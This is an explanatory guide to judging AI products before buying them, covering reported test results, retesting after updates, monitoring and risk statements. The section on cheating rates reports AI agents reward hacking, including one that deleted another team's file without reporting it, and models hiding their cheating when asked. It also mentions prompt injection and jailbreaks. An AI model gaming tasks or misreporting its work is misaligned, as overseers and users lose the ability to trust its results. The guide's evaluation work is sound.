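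A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a new model, describing how it tested the model and what it found. A hospital can add the weaknesses reported in the card, such as a tendency to invent sources, to its own list of failure modes. The card usually covers the model and the developer's own safeguards, not the products that other companies build on them, so it will not show how often a particular discharge tool gets a dose wrong. The developer also chooses which tests to report.

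An independent evaluator has less reason to present the model favourably but may be studying a different question from the buyer's. METR, a research group that evaluates advanced AI, has reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models could sabotage work, but that review is of little use to someone buying a summarisation tool. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) is a guide for outside evaluators, written by institutes in nine countries and the European Union. It covers automated tests of what models can do but leaves out studies of how people perform with a model's help, so an evaluator could follow the whole guide without observing a clinician correct a model's draft.

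Buyers should also ask who paid for a report. Gray Swan tests AI models for safety and security, and its sales page, *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, offers developers findings "rigorous enough to cite in your model card." Such findings may be sound, but a developer that pays for a private evaluation may be free to withhold bad results.

A certificate often concerns the supplier's organisation more than its product. To certify a company under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI, auditors check how it assigns responsibility for AI risks, assesses those risks and deals with problems. The standard sets no maximum error rate, so two certified suppliers can sell tools with very different error rates. The buyer should check that the certificate is current and covers the product it is considering.

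### Sorting a model's published results

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has public reports on 78 models. These reports partly overlap with the safety tests in a system card. The table sorts results from its November 2026 reports on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Lower scores are better.

| Test | Score | Hospital's discharge tool | Bank's customer-service agent |
|---|---|---|---|
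| Help with chemical weapons | GPT-6.2 Astra 1.4% | Not relevant | Not relevant |
| Help with biological weapons | GPT-6.2 Astra 2.9% | Not relevant | Not relevant |
| Cheating on tasks | GPT-6.2 Astra 0.8%, Gemini 4 Hydrogen 18.6% | Slightly relevant, since the tool only writes a draft | Relevant: the agent might record an identity check that it never made |
| Sycophancy | Gemini 4 Hydrogen 17.0% | Slightly relevant, since nobody converses with the tool | Relevant: the agent might accept a customer's false premise |
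| Dark patterns (manipulative tactics) | Gemini 4 Hydrogen 30.7% | Not relevant | Relevant: the agent might push a customer into a purchase |

Gray Swan also tests resistance to indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model will read. This matters to both buyers because a hospital receives scanned letters from outside and a bank receives documents from customers.

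None of these tests measures omissions or wrong doses, the errors that matter most to the hospital. A developer's own card may include medical benchmarks and rates of invented facts, which are closer to the hospital's needs but still rely on other people's test cases. The weapons results may also be relevant, because a model made very cautious about poisons might refuse to summarise the record of a patient who took an overdose. The hospital should include such records in its own tests.

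### A checklist for reported results

Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* suggests three questions for any reported result: what the claim is, what the test covered, and whether the two match. NIST's draft document, NIST AI 800-2, gives more detailed advice on automated benchmark tests of language models. The draft is mainly for technical staff who run tests, but people who buy AI can also use it, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

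NIST took comments until 31 March 2026 and does not seem to have published a final version by early December. The international guide, which dates from July, still cites the first draft. A NIST draft from November, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), covers a different subject, and comments on it are open until 22 February. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", meaning AI.)

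Suppose a supplier states that its tool is "98% accurate on discharge summaries". A buyer could use the draft's main points to question the claim:

| Point to check | Question for the supplier | Supplier's answer | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings | Which model version, instructions and sources of information did you use? | An earlier model version | The score does not apply to the product on sale |
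| Number of trials | How many records did you use, and how many drafts of each? | 50 records, one draft of each | The test cannot show whether results vary between runs |
| Uncertainty | What is the confidence interval? | None given | With 49 of 50 drafts correct, it runs from about 89% to almost 100% |
| Scope of the claim | Where did the records come from, and what counted as an error? | One hospital; invented facts only | The claim should be "free of invented facts in 49 of 50 drafts at one hospital" |

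Test settings can make a large difference to the results. Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that NIST considers internet access especially consequential, because a model may look up the answers. When NIST used software to search its past tests for cheating, it found agents that had solved tasks with information they were not meant to have. Human reviewers confirmed each case, but NIST warned that the software could have missed others. A buyer should therefore ask whether anyone has read the transcripts (the full records of what the model did) behind an agent's score.

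Transcripts can also show which errors an agent makes. In its comment on the draft, Princeton University describes using them to examine simulated customer service. The most common violation across all the models was a wrong charge or refund, which a bank could not have learned from the accuracy score. The Princeton researchers also found mistakes in the benchmark's answer key, which meant that an agent could lose marks for a confident, correct answer and so seem overconfident. After the team removed the faulty tasks, predictability scores improved for almost every agent.

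Automated grading needs a similar check. The international guide advises evaluators to compare automated grades with human judgements on a representative sample, and buyers can ask to see that comparison.

### What a comparison of cheating rates can support

Gray Swan launched its tracker on 1 December 2026. One of its 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking, in which an agent finds a shortcut that satisfies the scoring system without doing the job properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and finished without filing a report.

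Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, repeating each variant five times. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest cheating rates.

Chance cannot plausibly explain a gap that wide, but it could account for much of the order near the top. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, about as wide as 140 independent runs would give. With only 25 scenarios, a model that always cheated in one and never in the others would score 4%, and so would a model that cheated in 4% of runs in every scenario. A buyer could avoid the one bad situation in the first case, but would have to guard against cheating on every task in the second. Gray Swan publishes its results for each environment, so a buyer can look for signs that a model's cheating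 is concentrated in a few situations.

A low rate on these scenarios may not carry over to other tasks. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most did not admit it when asked. A model can also do well on one kind of test and badly on another. Google's newest models did worse than OpenAI's in tests for cheating but were among the most resistant to prompt injection.

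Some coverage has drawn broader conclusions, such as the one Cawley (2026) quotes in the headline *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Gray Swan's scores do not test whether cheating on minor tasks predicts problems where more is at stake. Anthropic's research from August gives that inference some support, since models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously, but it does not show how often a released model would cheat in a bank.

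Gray Swan has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells private evaluations to AI developers and is building 12 more benchmarks with Nvidia. It could gain by treating customers leniently or by exaggerating the problem. It pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did very badly on prompt injection, which is mild evidence against favouritism. Outsiders cannot check the test items because Gray Swan keeps them private, as NIST does in its AITE programme.

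A bank that wants an agent to handle payments could reasonably drop a model that cheated in half its runs, unless the supplier has better results from its own product. The bank should not use 0.8% as an estimate of how often its agent would cheat.

### Why an update can void earlier results

An error rate applies only to the version that was tested. Training can change billions of a model's parameters at once, and nobody can tell from the developer's list of improvements which outputs will differ. On Gray Swan's tests, Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1%. A buyer who relied on the Opus 5 result would have estimated a rate more than three times too high for Opus 5.5.

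An update can also make a model worse. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then began to withdraw the update three days later because the model had started to flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI's tests before release had looked good. Princeton University's tests of agents showed that a more accurate successor may be no more reliable.

Errors can increase even when the model stays the same. Major hallucinations rose when Asgari and colleagues kept the same model but added a step before drafting. Changes the hospital makes, such as a new template for nursing notes, can have similar effects.

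Old results are still partly useful after an update. Forecasts by Williams and colleagues suggest that the old rate is a fair first guess for the new version, but a retest is needed to show that the new version is within a tolerance. The list of failure modes, the test records and the grading rules can be reused, so the retest takes much less work than the first test.

### Contract terms

The buyer can only retest a change it knows about. Five contract terms would help:

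1. **Fixed versions.** The contract names the model version, instructions, data sources and settings, and the supplier may not replace any of them without agreement. "The latest model" would leave the choice to the supplier.
2. **Notice of change.** The supplier announces each change early enough for a retest and keeps the old version running meanwhile. An exception for urgent security repairs is sensible, with notice on the same day.
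3. **Access for testing.** The buyer may run its own records through the old and new versions, as often as it needs, before the change takes effect.
4. **Logs.** The supplier records the version, the input and the output for each use, and the buyer keeps the signed text. If someone later finds a fault, the buyer can identify every patient or customer it affected.
5. **Incident reports.** The supplier promptly tells all its customers about any severe failure at one of them, and how many times customers had used the product. A single hospital may never see a rare failure that is well known elsewhere.

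The law leaves many of these duties unclear. The report of NIST's May 2026 workshop on AI incidents, summarised in *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the matters that still need clarifying. The FDA's proposed master file might include a promise to give notice of updates, but developers would file it voluntarily.

Small buyers may be unable to get all five terms. A buyer that stays on a fixed version also misses improvements, and the developer will eventually retire that version. The buyer should therefore ask when that will happen and plan a retest before then.

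### What to retest

In a comment to NIST, *2025 HF Comments on NIST TEVV RFI*, the AI company Hugging Face argued that organisations need rules for when and how often to re-evaluate a system. One workable rule is to test more extensively after larger changes. After a small correction to the instructions, the hypothetical hospital group could rerun every record that has ever produced a serious error, several times each. For a new model, it would also need a comparison on fresh random records, a short shadow deployment and a gradual start on one ward.

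As when comparing two products, testers should run both versions on the same cases. Suppose a benefits agency runs 500 past cases through both versions of its letter-drafting tool:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 460 | 24 |
| **Old version wrong** | 10 | 6 |

The old version was wrong in 16 cases (3.2%) and the new one in 30 (6%). Only the 34 cases in which one version was right and the other wrong show which is better. The old version was right in 24 of these and the new one in 10. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2.4% of the time. The new version's error rate is probably between 0.5 and 5.1 percentage points higher, so the agency should keep the old one.

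Even if the 34 cases had split evenly, the new version's error rate could be up to about 2.3 percentage points higher than the old one's. Before the test, the agency should decide how large an increase it could accept and choose enough cases to rule out a larger one.

The hospital group would also have to repeat part of its seeded-error test. A new model may make fewer mistakes, but they may be more plausible, so the group's clinicians could catch a smaller share of them.

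### How many outputs to review

Some changes come without notice. To look for them, the hospital group could run the same few hundred test records every week and compare the facts in the drafts. It already knows the correct answers, so it can automate much of this work. But testing on fixed records cannot find problems with new kinds of patient, so the group also needs to review a random sample of current summaries.

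Suppose that 1% of its summaries normally contain some moderate error and the rate rises to 2%. The group reviews a batch of summaries and investigates if the number of errors reaches a limit. The table sets each limit so that a false alarm occurs in at most about 5% of batches:

| Summaries reviewed | Errors that trigger an investigation | Chance of a false alarm at 1% | Chance of noticing a rise to 2% |
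|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 2% | 14% |
| 500 | 10 | 3% | 54% |
| 1,000 | 16 | 5% | 85% |
| 2,000 | 29 | 3% | 97% |

The group therefore needs to review about 1,000 summaries to have a good chance of noticing that the rate has doubled. At ten minutes each, that takes about 167 hours. If clinicians review 100 a week, they need ten weeks. In that time the group issues about 19,000 summaries, and the higher rate causes about 190 extra errors.

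The group can detect the rise somewhat faster with a running score, called a CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart, than with separate batches. Each error adds log(2%/1%), or about 0.69, and each correct summary subtracts about 0.01. The score never drops below zero, and the group investigates when it reaches 4. With this rule, the group detects the rise after reviewing about 830 summaries on average, compared with almost 1,200 for batches of 1,000. False alarms are about equally rare with both methods.

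Neither method works for severe errors. The group would have to review about 100,000 summaries, its entire output for a year, to detect a rise from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 with the same confidence. If it reviewed 1,000 after the rate doubled, it would have about an 82% chance of finding no severe errors. This difficulty also limits how much the FDA could gain by accepting less evidence before sale in return for more monitoring.

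The group needs checks for severe errors that cover every summary. Software can compare each dose in a draft with the prescription record and count the mismatches. The group can also track how often clinicians change a medicine or a dose before signing. A sudden rise would suggest that the tool had changed, while a slow fall could mean either that the drafts had improved or that clinicians had stopped checking them carefully. The group should investigate each severe error as soon as anyone reports it.

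## Writing the risk statement and deciding

A hospital board or a bank's risk committee will rarely read the test reports behind a decision, so its members need a few sentences that give the measured failure rate, how high the true rate could be, and the conditions under which those figures hold.

### The parts of a risk statement

A supplier's claim that its tool is "98% accurate" does not tell a board whether the other 2% are spelling mistakes or fatal doses. A sound risk statement has eight parts, which the hypothetical hospital group could fill in from its test of 3,000 drafts:

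| Part | What to state | Hospital group's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Use | The task, and any human review | Drafting discharge summaries, before a clinician corrects them |
| Version | The exact system tested | Version 4.1 of the tool, with the tested model, instructions and settings |
| Population | Whose cases, and how testers chose them | Random sample of last year's discharges |
| Severity | Which errors count | Severe: could cause serious injury or death |
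| Rate | Failures and cases | 3 in 3,000 drafts, or 0.1% |
| Upper bound | The highest rate compatible with the test | 0.29%, at 97.5% confidence |
| Assumptions | What has to be true for the figures to hold | Graders noticed every severe error; future records resemble last year's |
| Expiry | When the figures lapse | At any change of model, instructions or record templates, and after twelve months at the latest |

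The upper bound matters because the same observed error rate can come from very different amounts of evidence. One error in 1,000 drafts and 100 errors in 100,000 are both 0.1%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.56% in the first case and only 0.12% in the second.

The group needs a separate statement for each grade of severity, and another for signed summaries.

### A standard profile, a grade or a safety case

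Risk statements usually reach decision makers inside a longer document. Sherman and Eisenberg, of the AI governance company Credo AI, propose a standard profile for corporate buyers and regulators who want an overview of a product's risks. It starts with a summary and the intended uses, then shows which of nine risk categories apply, such as privacy, security, fairness and performance. Test results and compliance with laws and standards follow. They wrote five examples, including profiles of Claude and Microsoft Copilot, from public information without the vendors' help. Outsiders can include facts that embarrass a developer, but they cannot see its unpublished tests.

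In the profile's summary table, a green tick means the developer has taken some measure against a risk, however little it helps. A discharge tool could earn a tick for performance and still get one dose in 100 wrong. Sherman and Eisenberg acknowledge that ticks give every risk equal weight. A reader might therefore worry as much about a model acquiring resources for itself, which Sherman and Eisenberg consider a distant risk, as about the same model applying racial stereotypes in hiring. The format can include benchmark scores but does not require a failure rate for the buyer's own use.

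A graded benchmark such as MLCommons' AILuminate, which compares general-purpose chatbots, is quicker to read. The latest numbered version of its safety test seems to be v1.1, which added French in February 2025 (insideHPC, *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities*, 2025). MLCommons' own overview still lists the safety test as v1.0, along with a draft v0.5 test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards). A buyer should therefore ask which version, language and test a grade comes from.

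For the official safety test, MLCommons sends a chatbot 12,000 unpublished prompts in each language, designed to draw out dangerous, illegal or otherwise undesirable answers. A group of specialised models judges the answers. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, explain how the result becomes a grade:

relative ratio = chatbot's share of unsafe answers / reference system's share

A ratio of up to 0.5 is graded "Very Good", 0.5 to 1.5 "Good", 1.5 to 3 "Fair", and above 3 "Poor". "Excellent" requires unsafe answers to at most 0.1% of prompts, whatever the ratio. The reference score is the worse of the scores of the two best-scoring small models with relatively open weights.

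Suppose the reference system gives unsafe answers to 2% of prompts and a chatbot does so for 0.9%. The ratio is 0.45, so the chatbot is rated "Very Good". If a later reference system gives unsafe answers to only 1%, the ratio rises to 0.9 and the same chatbot is rated "Good".

Ghosh and colleagues intend the overall grade to help nontechnical people make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a system. A hospital cannot use it that way, because the benchmark does not test for inaccurate medical advice. It also uses only single prompts, and its margin of error can span several grades. A chatbot that refused every request could in principle get the top grade, because the benchmark does not measure usefulness. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* explains that a good grade means relatively safe, not risk free, and advises against relying on the benchmark alone. Stanford HAI's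 *AI Index Report 2026* reports that several leading models were rated "Good" or "Very Good" in normal use, but all the models tested did worse under jailbreak attempts.

AILuminate is still among the better benchmarks. McGregor and colleagues scored 26 benchmarks and gave it the highest average, 74 out of 100, but only 51 for comprehensiveness. Some of them had also worked on AILuminate. MLCommons (2026) announced plans in February for a risk label aimed at procurement staff and other non-specialists. The plans are backed by KPMG, Qualcomm, Google and Microsoft, and Google and Microsoft sell models that the label could cover. The label would be convenient, but it would make the limits of the test easier to overlook.

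A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It suits regulators, boards and anyone else who has to take responsibility for a decision. British nuclear regulation formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, and industries from carmaking to healthcare have since adopted them. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe the usual structure of claims, arguments and evidence. For the hospital group it might look like this:

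- **Claim:** At most ten severe errors a year reach patients.
- **Argument:** The yearly number is the volume of summaries times the error rate in drafts times the share of errors that clinicians miss, and the upper limits of both rates keep it at ten or below.
- **Evidence:** The test of drafts, the seeded-error test and the number of discharges.

Anyone who doubts a safety case's claim can see which step to challenge. But the team that writes the case usually wants approval and may collect only evidence that supports it. Safety engineers call the result "paper safety", a document written to justify a decision already made. Feakins and colleagues argue that a team should start the case early in development and maintain it until the system is retired. They point out that in aviation, the argument for safety rests on design decisions throughout development as well as on the absence of crashes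 in tests. They also describe the view of Greenblatt, an alignment researcher, that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead of writing safety cases, and reply that a proper safety case consists largely of evidence about risks, collected throughout development.

A well-organized argument can also go further than its evidence supports. Lee and colleagues describe a government pilot in which OpenAI's GPT-4o replaced one of the two officials who score bids for contracts. On 200 synthetic bids, the model and an official were inconsistent 2.8% of the time, compared with 3.0% for two officials. The team concludes that the new process is no worse than the old one. The team measured consistency because no definitive correct scores exist, but two reviewers can agree on the wrong bidder. If the percentages are shares of the 200 bids, the difference is also less than one bid.

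| Format | Whom it serves | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Standard profile (Sherman and Eisenberg) | Buyers drawing up a shortlist; regulators | A tick does not show how much risk remains |
| AILuminate grade (MLCommons) | People comparing general chatbots | Readers may take a relative grade on hostile prompts as approval for their own use |
| Safety case | Boards, regulators and others who answer for the decision | A persuasive argument can hide weak or selected evidence |

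The hospital group could use the first two to choose which products to test, but it needs a safety case to decide whether to deploy one. The claim in the safety case depends on a calculation.

### Combining the error rate and the catch rate

In the replay of past records, 0.1% of drafts contained a severe error. In the seeded-error test, clinicians missed 20% of the errors. The central estimate is therefore

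100,000 summaries × 0.1% × 20% = 20 severe errors a year.

The upper limits are 0.292% for the error rate and 26.2% for the share missed, which together give

100,000 × 0.292% × 26.2% ≈ 77 a year.

Both figures exceed the tolerance of ten. The lower limits of the two rates give only three a year, so the tool may be good enough, but the tests cannot show that it is. The group requires evidence of safety before use.

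The group uses one-sided 97.5% limits for both rates, which are the upper ends of the usual 95% intervals. Each limit has at most a 2.5% chance of being too low, so the chance that at least one is too low is at most 5%. The figure of 77 is therefore an upper limit with at least 95% confidence. Two one-sided 95% limits would guarantee only 90% confidence. The method is cautious because both rates are unlikely to be at their limits at once. A less cautious calculation would give a limit of roughly 55, which is still far above ten.

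The limits account only for chance, so the group should also vary its assumptions. If the graders noticed only 80% of the severe errors in the drafts, the central estimate would rise from 20 to 25. If clinicians missed 40% of errors in everyday work instead of 20%, the estimate would rise from 20 to 40.

The statement for the board could read:

> If version 4.1 of the tool drafts every patient's discharge summary, and clinicians correct and sign each one, about 20 severe errors will reach patients each year across 100,000 summaries. With at least 95% confidence, the true number is no higher than 77. These figures hold only if graders noticed every severe error, clinicians catch real errors as often as planted ones, and future records resemble last year's. They expire after twelve months, or sooner if the model, instructions or record templates change.

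### Leaving out patients on high-risk medicines

All three severe errors were wrong doses of anticoagulants. The group therefore considers using the tool only for patients who take no high-risk medicines, a category that includes anticoagulants, insulin and strong opioids. This would exclude 600 of the 3,000 test patients (20%) and all three severe errors.

The remaining 2,400 drafts contain no severe errors. At 97.5% confidence, the upper limit after *n* error-free cases is about 3.7/*n*, slightly higher than the 3/*n* of the rule of three, which uses 95%. For 2,400 cases it is 0.154%. The group would use the tool for 80,000 summaries a year, so the number of severe errors reaching patients could be as high as

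80,000 × 0.154% × 26.2% ≈ 32.

The restriction more than halves the upper limit but does not bring it within the tolerance. To do that, the group would have to show that the error rate in drafts is no higher than

10 / (80,000 × 26.2%) ≈ 0.048%,

which takes about 7,700 drafts without a single severe error.

These have to be new cases, because the group chose the restriction after seeing where the errors were, and almost any test can be made to look perfect that way. If all three errors had come from the stroke ward, the group might have excluded that ward and again had no errors left. For the same reason, even the limit of 32 is probably too optimistic.

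The group could collect the new drafts in about five weeks of shadow deployment. Grading them at ten minutes each would take almost 1,300 hours. A good tool could still fail the test. If its true rate were one severe error in 10,000 drafts, only about 1.6 severe errors a year would reach patients, but the tool would have only a 46% chance of making none in 7,700 drafts. With a test of about 11,700 drafts, the group could allow one severe error, which would raise the chance of passing to about 67%. The group must choose between the two sizes before the test starts.

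The restriction also changes the kinds of error clinicians have to catch. With most of the dangerous doses gone, omissions may make up a larger share of the remaining severe errors. The group should therefore measure the catch rate again, using errors typical of the remaining patients. It also needs to test the software that excludes patients, since an incomplete prescription record could cause the software to miss someone who takes a blood thinner.

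### The options and the cost of refusing

| Option | Severe errors reaching patients each year | What the group would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Approve for all patients | About 20, possibly 77 | Accept more harm than its tolerance allows |
| Restrict to patients without high-risk medicines | None seen in testing, possibly 32 | Write the other 20,000 summaries by hand |
| Add a pharmacist's check | About 2, possibly 11 or 12 | Pay for the check and measure its catch rate |
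| Test more before deciding | No change during the test | Grade about 7,700 fresh drafts |
| Refuse | Whatever the present rate is | Continue as now |

The row for the pharmacist's check assumes a second seeded-error test, in which pharmacists review 200 planted errors that clinicians have already missed and catch 180. Their miss rate is 10%, with an upper limit of 15%, so the estimate falls from 20 to 2 and its upper limit from 77 to between 11 and 12. With three limits in the calculation, the guaranteed confidence drops to 92.5%. The planted errors would have to include missing allergies and other patients' medicines as well as wrong doses.

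On this evidence, the group should not approve the tool yet. The most sensible course is to combine two of the options by running the restricted version in shadow deployment and grading about 7,700 fresh drafts. If these contain no severe errors and the catch rate holds up for the remaining patients, the group can start a limited pilot. If they contain even one severe error, the restricted use fails the test, and the group will have to add a check or wait for a better version.

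Whether refusing the tool is safer depends on how many severe errors clinicians make without it. Suppose the group grades 5,000 summaries that its clinicians wrote and signed without the tool, and finds ten severe errors. That implies about 200 a year, with a lower limit of 96. This lower limit is above the tool's upper limit of 77, so refusing the tool would probably result in about 180 more severe errors a year than using it. The group could then reasonably approve the tool for a limited period, even though it does not meet the group's tolerance.

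If the 5,000 summaries contained no severe errors, current practice could still produce up to about 74 a year. The group would then have no evidence that the tool was an improvement, and waiting for the larger test would be easier to justify.

### Whether the figures are falsely precise

Critics can object that "20 severe errors a year" sounds like a measurement but rests on three errors, a staged test of clinicians and several assumptions that nobody can fully check. A board may trust a wrong number more than an admission of doubt. If approval requires a figure below ten, staff who want the tool also have a reason to choose assumptions that keep the figure under that limit.

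Some published methods deserve this criticism. Sherman and Eisenberg warn that without data on actual harm, risk scores depend on subjective weights and reflect the biases of whoever assigns them. Lee and colleagues illustrate an argument from thresholds with a system whose estimated risk score of 0.18 is acceptable because the organisation's limit is 0.25. The example gives no margin of error. If the true score could be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.30, the comparison would not show whether the system was within the limit.

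The hospital group's figures are easier to defend because they count events that people can check and come with a range. The range, from three to 77, is wide enough to show that the estimate is imprecise, and the group could round 77 to 80 without losing anything. A board that approved the tool as "low risk" without giving numbers would still be accepting an unknown number of severe errors, and nobody could later show that the estimate had been wrong. Without the calculation, the board might also have taken 2,400 clean drafts as proof that the restricted use was safe.

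The objection is strongest for failures nobody has thought of, because no confidence interval covers an error the graders did not know to look for. The risk statement should describe such gaps in words, without inventing a probability for them.

The group can test its decision by checking whether it would change if the assumptions were somewhat wrong. The decision on use with all patients would not change, because clinicians would have to catch 90% of severe errors to bring even the central estimate down to ten. The decision on restricted use is much more sensitive to the assumptions. After 7,700 error-free drafts, the upper limit would be almost exactly ten, but it would be about 15 if clinicians missed 40% of errors in everyday work. The group should therefore measure the share of errors that clinicians catch again during the pilot, before it extends the tool to all 80,000 summaries.
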